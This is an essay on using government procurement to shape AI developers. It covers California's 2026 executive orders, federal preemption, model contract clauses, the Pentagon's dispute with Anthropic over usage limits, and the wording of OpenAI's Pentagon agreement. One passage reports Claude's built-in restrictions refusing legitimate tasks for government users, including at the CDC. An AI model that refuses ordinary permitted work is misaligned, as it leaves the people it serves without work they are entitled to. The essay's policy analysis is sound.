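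The most ambitious claim is that evidence produced for the government will be useful to everyone else. A safety test is expensive to run, but its results cost almost nothing to share, so a vendor that has documented its model for one agency can give the same document to a hospital or a bank. *California's AI Transparency Stack* (Hake, 2026) describes the state as betting that the evidence it gets as a buyer "can become infrastructure the rest of the market reuses." *The Government Contractor* (2026), a legal journal, similarly expects California's terms to influence companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. These predictions depend on vendors being free to share what they gave the government, and on private customers caring enough to ask for it.

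### California's order

California is the largest American government to have openly adopted this view. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* on March 30, 2026, calling procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior." He gave state agencies 120 days, until July 28, to do most of the work it requires.

The main task was to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell to the state. A company would "attest to and explain" its safeguards against misuse of its technology. The order lists illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, models with harmful bias, and violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance and detention. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

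Newsom also asked for advice on barring companies that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. The rest of the order mostly promotes the state's own use of AI, through vetted tools for employees, more training and a pilot service to help residents deal with government after events such as a disaster or a new job. This fits the theory, because a government that buys more AI has more influence over the companies that sell it.

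Newsom's order gave two departments until July 28 to send him recommendations, and he could then adopt, change or ignore them. Some commentators expected much more from that deadline. In Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), Cat Casey, who advises law firms on AI, wrote that the standards would start "gating access" to the state's economy that day. She also argued that companies could not lobby against a certification before it took effect, but suppliers spent much of 2026 getting GSA to rewrite its clause before the clause took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) more accurately calls the order "legally modest in its ambition." The law firm Akin notes in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies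 to revisit existing contracts.

Most of the visible results by July were in government purchasing. On June 29 the Department of Technology, acting under an earlier order, announced contracts that let state and local bodies buy low-risk generative AI on terms the state has already negotiated (*New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts*, 2026). On July 1 it opened its own assistant, Poppy, to departments across the state, after a pilot with more than 2,700 employees. The department's announcement, *Poppy* (2026), presents the assistant as part of Newsom's 2023 order on AI. Poppy gives employees access to several companies' models through one platform, so the state could presumably drop a supplier that broke its conditions without retraining its staff. The department's *Comprehensive GenAI Training Guide* (2026), from June, includes lessons for procurement staff on contract language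 for AI safeguards and on what to do when state and federal rules diverge.

There is much less evidence of the certifications. NationGraph's *California’s AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in*, published in August, treats the standards as finished but names no document that contains them. It also counts nine requests for AI proposals in California in the 30 days to August 27, about three times the monthly average, and concludes that agencies had been waiting for the new rules. That inference is weak, because several of the buyers were local bodies that the order does not direct, such as the San Diego police, and there were 17 such requests in July 2025, when there was no deadline. When Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, he listed the March order among his administration's actions on AI but did not mention any certification. The departments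 may well have sent him their recommendations, but vendors do not appear to have anything to certify yet.

Even a finished certification would rely on vendors' own attestations, with no outside check. A commentary in the trade publication Government Technology supported the aim of having vendors attest that their AI avoids harmful bias but doubted that certification alone would be enough.

By the autumn, Newsom had turned to legislation for the most serious risks. After reports that AI agents had hacked companies and that people had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons, he issued a September order calling for recommendations on changing the state's AI safety laws. The recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training and after release,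 and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state would also be able to cap AI systems' development of their own successors. These rules would apply to developers whether or not they sell to the state government. Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to "move quickly with the Legislature" on standards, verification and shutdown powers in *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions published by the governor's office.

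A supporter of purchasing could reply that Becerra has yet to introduce a bill, whereas Newsom only had to sign an order in March. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of advanced AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use "existing authorities" because AI development would not pause for the legislative calendar. Purchasing is one of those authorities. But eight months after the March order, its certifications seem no closer to binding anyone than the proposed laws do. California also had an AI safety statute in force before Newsom signed the order. The argument that purchasing is the best *available* tool is stronger at the federal level, where Congress has passed no comparable law.

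The order goes further on supply chain risk designations, which are formal findings that exclude a supplier's product from government systems on security grounds. The Defense Department had given Anthropic one after the company refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses. Newsom told the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation. If the officer finds it improper, the state will issue guidance so that its agencies can "continue to easily procure from that company." Newsom's press release, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), describes this as a way to separate the state's procurement approvals from the federal government's if needed.

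California can't restore a company's federal business, but it can keep its own buyers from rejecting a supplier just because the federal government has. That might matter to a company deciding whether to accept federal terms it dislikes. The provision covers new designations, and Newsom signed the order after the Anthropic dispute had begun, so it is unclear whether the provision applies to the dispute that evidently prompted it.

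### Federal limits on state buyers

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order intended to restrain state AI laws. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws and ties some federal funding to states' compliance, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*. It also calls for a legislative proposal under which federal law would preempt, or override, state AI laws.

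The federal order exempts state procurement only in part. Its proposal to Congress would not preempt lawful state rules on "state government procurement and use of AI," as quoted by Government Technology. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute likewise describes the exemption as a limit on what the federal framework would propose to preempt, so it does not cover the task force or the funding conditions. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026), thinks the administration could challenge parts of Newsom's order as "onerous," the federal order's term for the state laws it objects to. California would have a reasonable defense, since states generally have more legal room as buyers than as regulators.

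The president cannot preempt state law by himself, as Representative Ted Lieu pointed out when Trump signed the order. Congress could, but it turned down two attempts in 2025. Senators voted 99–1 in the summer to strip a pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. In December, House Republican leaders left preemption out of the final defense bill, as Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported. No preemption law had passed by early December 2026. If Congress adopts one with the exemption Trump described, purchasing could become the main way for states to influence AI developers, and states would have a strong reason to use contracts to impose requirements they could no longer legislate.

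### Common clauses for many buyers

Casey warned that there might soon be "50 states with 50 procurement standards pulling in different directions." Small vendors would suffer most, because a large company can employ people to answer 50 questionnaires. Supporters of purchasing mostly acknowledge this danger and respond with shared templates.

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI come in a full version for systems that EU law classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. Under the full version, the supplier must have a risk management system in place before delivery, covering foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights. Australia's model clauses cover both companies that sell AI to the government and consultants who use AI in their work for it. A buyer can use the clauses to require consultants to get its approval before using AI.

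The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies that San José started in 2023, has a template agreement for vendors. According to Polsky and Doty, one of whom worked on AI for San José, it requires the vendor to keep an accurate fact sheet, explain how its system produces outputs and "demonstrate that bias is effectively managed." In Europe, a supplier of a high-risk system will owe much the same duties under the EU's AI Act, so the European clauses mainly give the buyer its own right to enforce them. An American city that uses the coalition's agreement often has no other legal basis for requiring these things of a vendor.

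The coalition has grown quickly, from more than 150 agencies in March 2024 to about 900 by June 2026, with over 3,000 individual members. It keeps vendors off its procurement committee. But an agency can join without using the template in any contract, and figures on use are scarce for all three sets of clauses. In Kim and Kesari's own count of state contracts, only 2.4% of provisions concerned fairness or accountability, which suggests that many buyers have yet to adopt anything similar. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers that lists all three templates, warns that unrealistic demands for accuracy or transparency can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

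States can also share whole contracts. One state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and others buy on those terms. More than four in five of the state AI contracts in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's dataset came through a single such program, NASPO ValuePoint, which belongs to the state procurement officials' association. If its lead states added good AI clauses, most of the country could use them without 50 separate negotiations. Omissions in the shared contracts spread just as efficiently, which worries Kim and Kesari.

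Polsky and Doty think the market will push everyone toward common terms anyway, because technology companies don't want to sell one AI system in California and a different one in Texas. This is probably right for states and cities, but less certain for the federal government, since some large developers already maintain separate versions for it.

Templates solve the problem of buyers wording similar requirements differently, but they don't help when buyers want opposite things, as California and the Trump administration do on bias. A vendor that adjusted its model to satisfy California might have to explain the change to a federal customer who disapproves of it, because M-26-04 lets federal agencies ask about such changes.

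### Frontier safety as a condition of sale

Most of these proposals concern ordinary harms from government software, such as unfair decisions and leaked data. Polsky and Doty describe this as a division of labor in which national governments lead on catastrophic risks and local ones on everyday uses. In principle, though, a buyer could refuse any model whose developer hadn't tested it for dangerous capabilities or protected its weights from theft.

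A few federal proposals have taken this approach. In 2024, Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required agencies to classify AI systems by risk before buying them and to include terms on safety, security and incident reporting in their contracts. The bill did not become law, but Congress went further on security in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as tampering and theft, and provides for applying the standards through defense contracts. Congress was still working on the fiscal year 2027 act in early December 2026.

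California's new verification system could give government buyers more rigorous evidence of a model's safety than the vendor's own claims. A law Newsom signed in September lets the state certify independent organizations to assess AI models for safety risks. A state agency could then buy only models that one of these organizations had approved, without needing its own experts on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Agencies could not use this condition until the state publishes its criteria for the organizations, which it must do by May 1, 2027. The condition would also depend on a statute, which weakens the claim that purchasing can work without legislation.

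Government purchasing may work better for security than for most other safety goals, because a developer often serves all its customers from the same model. If it protects the weights properly for the Defense Department, a thief can't steal them from the commercial service either. This only works if the contract covers every place where the developer keeps the model. Otherwise, the developer could secure a separate government copy and leave the original, which has the same weights, no better protected than before.

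## The case that the buyer must be free of the seller's limits

The Trump administration has used the government's purchasing power to get AI companies to offer fewer safeguards than they otherwise would, though people who want to govern AI through purchasing usually expect the government to ask for more. The administration argues that a company selling AI to the government, above all to the military, should have no say in which lawful tasks the government uses it for. After Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused in early 2026 to drop two of its limits on use, the Defense Department stopped buying from the company and tried to stop its contractors from buying from it too.

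### The administration's argument

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, requires the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." A usage policy is a developer's list of things customers may not do with its model. Hegseth gave the under secretary in charge of acquisition until July 8 to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. This language lets the government use a system for any legal purpose, whatever the supplier's policy. Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, with no higher standard because a machine is involved.

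The main argument for this policy is that power over national defense belongs to public officials. Voters elect the president and Congress, and courts can stop either from breaking the law. A company's executives are unelected, and they can write a usage policy in private and change it when they like. If they can forbid a lawful mission, they have taken over some of the officials' power. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, compares AI with aircraft from Boeing or Lockheed. "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to," he said in a podcast interview that the military blogger CDR Salamander transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026).

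Even people who approve of Anthropic's limits can accept this argument. Someone who is glad that one company won't help with mass surveillance may disapprove when another won't help defend an ally its owner dislikes, but the same principle protects both refusals. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." His think tank, the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in one of the resulting court cases.

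Officials also argue that a commander needs to know before an operation what the equipment will do, and that a vague limit causes trouble even if the supplier never enforces it, because someone has to stop and work out whether it applies. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official complained of considerable gray area around both of Anthropic's limits. The official thought it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with the company or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

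Michael's favorite example is a hypersonic missile that the military has two minutes to shoot down. He says he asked Anthropic's leaders whether their terms would allow an AI system to help, and they told him to call them. He also says Anthropic denies this. He told a court that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, the company's leaders said the department would have to phone for an exception in real time. In the podcast interview, Michael complained of finding 25 pages of restrictions in the old contracts, including one on managing battles. That complaint reminded CDR Salamander of planning operations in Kabul around "national caveats", the restrictions that allied governments put on their troops. Some contingents could not leave their bases, so the number of soldiers in a district was a poor guide to how many could fight.

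Hegseth's other objection was to political slant. He wrote that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and he ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days, to serve as a primary criterion for buying. He was extending to the military an aim the White House had set for civilian agencies in the Unbiased AI Principles. The case for this aim is strong, though limited. Taxpayers of every party pay for these systems, and an intelligence analyst who asks whether an enemy is about to attack needs the most accurate answer available. The analyst may also be unable to notice a slant the developer trained into the model.

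It is hard to decide what counts as a slant. In the same passage, Hegseth declared that "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion and social ideology" had no place in the department, which is itself a political judgment. A model tuned to share that judgment would be no more neutral than one tuned to reject it. He also treated slant and usage limits as parts of one problem, but a slanted model gives its user a worse answer without warning, whereas a usage limit is written into the contract, where the customer can read it and decline to sign. President Trump later called Anthropic a "woke" company, but neither of the uses it refused concerned the politics of Claude's answers.

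### The dispute with Anthropic

Most of the facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, including when the department cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting.

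In the fall of 2025, the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. Michael's complaint about 25 pages of restrictions concerned the old contracts, so Anthropic had probably dropped much of what he objected to before the dispute reached its height.

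Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet conduct it reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic defended the limit on surveillance because it believed that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address," and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei told Michael that these judgments came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. The company also had a moral reason, because it thought that giving up the limits would betray its founders' purpose in creating it.

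Amodei denied wanting a say in operations. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) later accepted that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The company was claiming a right to decline a sale on terms it disliked, which is much narrower than a right to make the department keep buying.

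On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. The two threats are in tension, since the first treats Claude as a danger to the military and the second as indispensable to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

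The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate the company and that no business dealing with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." GSA quickly suspended Claude on USAi, a platform it offers to other agencies, and within days the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs announced that they were cutting off access.

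Hegseth signed two designations on March 3. One used 10 U.S.C. 3252, a defense statute that lets him exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems. The other used 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security across federal purchasing. Both concern what the government buys, directly or through contractors, so they are narrower than the ban in Hegseth's post. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon announced the designation on March 5. Toropin (2026), in an Associated Press report, called the step unprecedented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

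The dispute is still in the courts. The California court set aside the first designation in August, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second in September, and in October Anthropic asked all of that court's judges to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that they probably would. The rest of the government has been less consistent than the Pentagon. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. In September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

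### The suppliers that took its place

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It had reportedly agreed with the department on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo. Amodei runs a competitor and wrote the memo the day his company lost the business, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. In principle, a developer can sign a contract that allows any lawful use and still keep technical safeguards, such as filters and trained refusals. How much these safeguards restrain the customer depends on who controls them and whether the contract lets the customer insist on their removal.

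The acceptances by xAI and Google are harder to date. In September, Michael said that military users of Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system, were already working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, added Google to the list, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Neither man described the companies' terms. Hegseth's instruction covers every contract for AI services, so xAI and Google have presumably accepted some version of "any lawful use", but this inference doesn't show what safeguards they kept.

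Open-weight models come closest to what the administration wants. The military can retrain one that refuses too much, and the developer has no practical way to enforce any license it attaches.

Purchasing pressure clearly changed Anthropic's terms. The company gave up most of its restrictions on military use at the department's request, before anyone threatened it with a designation. The evidence about its competitors is weaker. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and if that is true, they may have had little to give up. But throughout, the pressure served only to remove limits that Anthropic had adopted for safety. When Anthropic kept two of them, it lost its military business to companies that the department found easier to deal with. GSA's March draft would have extended a similar term to civilian contracts if suppliers had not objected.

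This is awkward for anyone who hopes to improve AI safety through government contracts, because the government can use them to demand either more testing or fewer restrictions, depending on who is in office. The episode also shows the extent of the government's leverage, since Anthropic lost the sale but kept its last two limits despite the threats.

The department's position was weaker than Hegseth made it sound. He told Amodei that he had many other vendors, but Michael said in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, estimated in March that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products. The six months that Trump and Hegseth had allowed ran out at the end of August,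 and on September 10 Michael said the move was about 90% complete on classified systems. The department could not quickly switch suppliers in February, which may be why it made threats that a customer with ready alternatives would not have needed.

### Whether "lawful" settles the question

A rule of "any lawful use" makes clear who decides, but it is much less helpful when no law addresses the use. Surveillance law developed when watching people took a lot of work. Federal agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without warrants, on the view that no law forbids it. Human analysts could never read more than a small part of such data, but an AI system could combine it with other records into a profile of nearly everyone. Each step might be lawful even though no legislature had considered the result.

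Courts do adapt, but slowly. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. The decision came seven years after investigators obtained the records, and it did not address data the government buys.

The law of war leaves a similar gap for weapons. It requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions, but it does not specify how long a person must spend on each target. The Defense Department's own directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it is a policy that a secretary can rewrite, and Hegseth has ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy.

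Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. On ordinary working hours, staff time per strike has fallen from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar insists that AI is not picking the targets, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons might not cover such a system, because a person remains involved. The example supports the official who complained about gray areas. It also shows that a use can be lawful and formally under human control even when the person has almost no time to think about each strike.

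The administration has a good reply: Congress should fill gaps in the law, and a company that fills them itself is making public policy without hearings or votes. This would be decisive if Anthropic had been able to bind the government, but its refusal left the law unchanged and the department free to buy from someone else, as it then did. The argument from democracy shows that a company should not have the final say over what the military does, but not that every company must help. When only one company has a suitable model, however, its refusal works much like a veto. If Michael is right about the Pentagon's dependence on Claude, Anthropic was in roughly that position in February. That is the best justification for the department's alarm, though having more suppliers would solve the problem.

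Michael's comparison with aircraft supports his case less than it first appears to. A manufacturer doesn't choose where the Air Force flies, but it does state what loads and speeds the plane can take. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was largely of this kind, since he thought the product could not do this work safely. An air force can still exceed those limits at its own risk, so the comparison supports a prominent warning better than a contractual ban. The comparison doesn't help much on surveillance, where Anthropic's main worry was that Claude might work too well.

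### Reliability without access

Michael made the reliability case formally in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. The government relied mainly on this memorandum to justify the designations to the California court. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." He also suggested that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

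The technical facts do not support the government's claim about hidden access. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or a contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy, or see what users ask it. The model does not change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a new one, which cloud companies and the department test first. The military usage policy was only a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The California court recorded that the government eventually backed away from its claim about hidden access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

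A developer that runs the model on its own servers can suddenly cut off a customer regardless of what the contract permits, even if it has signed an "any lawful use" clause. A buyer worried about losing service in the middle of an operation should therefore care at least as much about where the model runs as about the usage policy.

Even if the supplier has no access to a deployed model, some of the reliability concern remains, because the model keeps its trained refusals. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In 2025, for instance, the commercial version refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Contract language alone would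 not have prevented the problem, because a supplier can waive every usage limit and still deliver a model that refuses, which the customer will discover only by testing it.

A supplier can also withhold its next model. Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and if a company stopped delivering them, the military would fall behind even while the old version kept running. Thayer's argument that a vendor can create operational risk without intending sabotage is most convincing here. But it applies to any important supplier, including one that goes bankrupt or loses interest in government work.

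Two of the three appeals judges raised a broader worry at a hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Both descriptions apply equally to ChatGPT and Grok, so they are reasons to test every model thoroughly and to keep all models out of decisions where one failure could kill people, which is close to Amodei's case for the weapons limit. The judges' worry is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's strategy, where he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," meaning the risk that an AI system does something people didn't intend.

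The same strategy contained a better way to avoid depending on one supplier. Hegseth told program managers to build AI systems from parts that outside companies could replace without the main contractor's help. Michael now says that relying on one model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic." Sankar claims that replacing Claude had no operational impact, though he has an interest in saying so because he sells the software in which it was replaced. If he is right, the department could have protected itself by buying from several companies and letting Anthropic's contract end, without declaring the company a threat to national security.

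## The case that contracts cannot replace public law

Anthropic and the Defense Department fought over what a contract should say about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar whose test GSA adopted for its AI clause, thinks a contract is the wrong place to settle such questions. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and describes it as "profoundly inadequate."

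Her argument begins with the fact that a contract, unlike a statute, binds only those who sign it. If OpenAI accepts a limit on surveillance, xAI doesn't have to, and the Pentagon can avoid one supplier's limit by buying from another.

The public also sees much less of a contract than of a statute. Congress publishes its bills and debates them openly, whereas an agency and a company negotiate in private and choose what to release. OpenAI negotiated its Pentagon agreement in a few days and published excerpts. After a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced new terms on social media. The company did not say whether it had signed an ordinary contract or an "other transaction" agreement, so outsiders can't tell which rules would govern a dispute. This objection is weaker for standard clauses such as GSA's, which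 anyone can read.

If a contract allows every lawful use, someone must decide what is lawful, and when the military is about to use the system, the government decides. A supplier that disagrees must usually keep working while it pursues a claim, and if it wins, it usually gets money. It might be able to terminate the agreement, but by then the use it objected to has already happened. Tillipman doubts that a military supplier could even terminate. She cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

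AI may make late remedies less useful. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) points out that carrying out a legally doubtful policy once took months of staff work, which gave courts and Congress time to step in. An AI system might do the same work in days. The group, which lobbies for AI safeguards, gives the example of an agency that profiles disability applicants to find those most likely to give up after a denial. The group believes no current law forbids this, although most AI companies' terms do.

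### Command and spending

The British legal scholar Terence Daintith distinguished between governing by command and governing by spending, which he later called *imperium* and *dominium*. In *Legal Analysis of Economic Policy*, Daintith (1982) imagined a government that wants to limit television imports. It could set a quota, which every importer would have to obey, or offer a cheaper television license to anyone who bought a British set. Some people would still buy foreign sets, but the license policy would succeed if enough people bought British ones instead.

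A procurement condition binds only the suppliers that accept it. This works for protecting agency data, because the government benefits from each supplier that accepts. It is a poor way to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons, because a single developer that declines the government's business could provide enough help to cause the harm.

Daintith also saw that a government can't redirect its spending freely, because it needs what it buys. In his example, moving enough British public money to noticeably change the economy would have disrupted the services that money paid for. The Pentagon faced a similar problem in February 2026, when it threatened to stop buying the one model it relied on.

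Albert Sanchez-Graells, who studies procurement law at the University of Bristol, writes in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the lack of regulation has made procurement a "regulatory gatekeeper," a role "it cannot effectively carry out." He cites the European Union's model clauses, whose article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity leaves the actual requirements to two annexes. In the March 2025 version, one annex was blank and the other almost blank, so a city official who doesn't know how accurate a fraud detector should be would get no help from them.

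Other model contracts fill such gaps with "good industry practice" and let the parties define it. Sanchez-Graells expects suppliers, who usually have more bargaining power, to agree to a strict clause and then weaken it in the technical definitions. He wants binding standards set outside the contract, which the contract could cite. GSA's clause has the same weakness, since it calls for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy without specifying how accurate a model must be. The government's right to run its own tests partly makes up for this, but only at agencies with staff who can design them.

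### The wording of OpenAI's agreement

The excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) show that what a contract forbids can depend on a few words. The agreement lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes," OpenAI's version of "any lawful use," and then sets limits that mostly refer to other rules. The department may use the system for domestic law enforcement only as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the use of the military as a police force) and other law. One clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law or department policy requires human control.

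A later secretary could loosen the department's policy. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today," so it would keep the old standard. But the published wording specifies a version of only one rule, the department's weapons directive from January 2023. It lists the surveillance statutes with the years Congress first passed them, and Congress has amended them since. The wording that fixes the other rules in their current form may be in parts of the contract that OpenAI hasn't published.

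The first version of the agreement barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that the law does not stop agencies from using AI to analyze data they buy from brokers. On March 2, OpenAI announced two new sentences. Under the first, the system, "consistent with applicable laws," shall "not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the second, the department states its understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data it has bought.

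Tillipman reads "consistent with applicable laws" as tying the ban to laws that the Pentagon interprets. If she is right, the ban adds little, because the department could do whatever its lawyers considered legal. But the second new sentence, which she does not discuss, makes her reading harder to defend. If buying and analyzing the data is lawful, a ban on using it to deliberately monitor people must forbid something the law allows, or it would have no purpose. OpenAI probably won a real concession, and it has the department's understanding in writing.

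The word "intentionally" is a bigger problem, because officials who ask for something else and get profiles of Americans as a by-product can say they never intended to monitor anyone. The second sentence has the same weakness, since it covers only "deliberate" monitoring. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition." The published wording doesn't define domestic surveillance, and she suggests either defining it to include foreseeable by-products or setting procedures for handling them.

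OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That promise doesn't appear in the contract language OpenAI quoted. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions.

### One surveillance request

Suppose the security office at a naval base has bought a year of phone location data covering two million people, nearly all of them Americans. An officer asks OpenAI's model to find every phone that has been both near the base's fence and inside a foreign consulate, and work out where their owners sleep.

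The officer makes the first decision, perhaps with a department lawyer. They can describe the task as a search for foreign spies in which Americans' home addresses are incidental, and conclude that they are not intentionally conducting domestic surveillance. OpenAI takes no part in that decision. Its software may block the request within seconds, but if it doesn't, the officer gets the list that afternoon.

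A few weeks later, an OpenAI engineer with a security clearance might notice the request and object that working out where particular people sleep is obviously deliberate monitoring. Under an ordinary contract, OpenAI could submit a claim, first to a contracting officer who works for the department, but resolving it could take months or years. Under an other transaction, OpenAI would follow whatever dispute procedure the agreement contained.

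Even if OpenAI won, it could collect little in damages, because the request cost it no money. OpenAI names termination as its remedy, but that would end its own business with the department, and the officer would still have the list.

The people on the list have even fewer options. They did not sign the agreement, so they generally can't sue to enforce it. In *The Contracting State*, Jody Freeman warned of government contracts in general that the people they are meant to benefit may have no way to take part in them or seek redress. The people on the list could sue under the Fourth Amendment, but they would first have to find out about the search. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had collected their communications or was about to.

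A statute could require a judge to consider an officer's reasons before the search. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required law enforcement and intelligence agencies to get a court order for much of this data instead of buying it. The Senate never voted on the bill.

### Limits the supplier can enforce

A supplier that runs its own model can enforce its limits without waiting for a court. OpenAI provides its model only through the cloud and says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack," the filters and other safeguards around it. Anthropic had no such control over the copies of Claude it had handed over. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement because it can stop a forbidden use before it happens.

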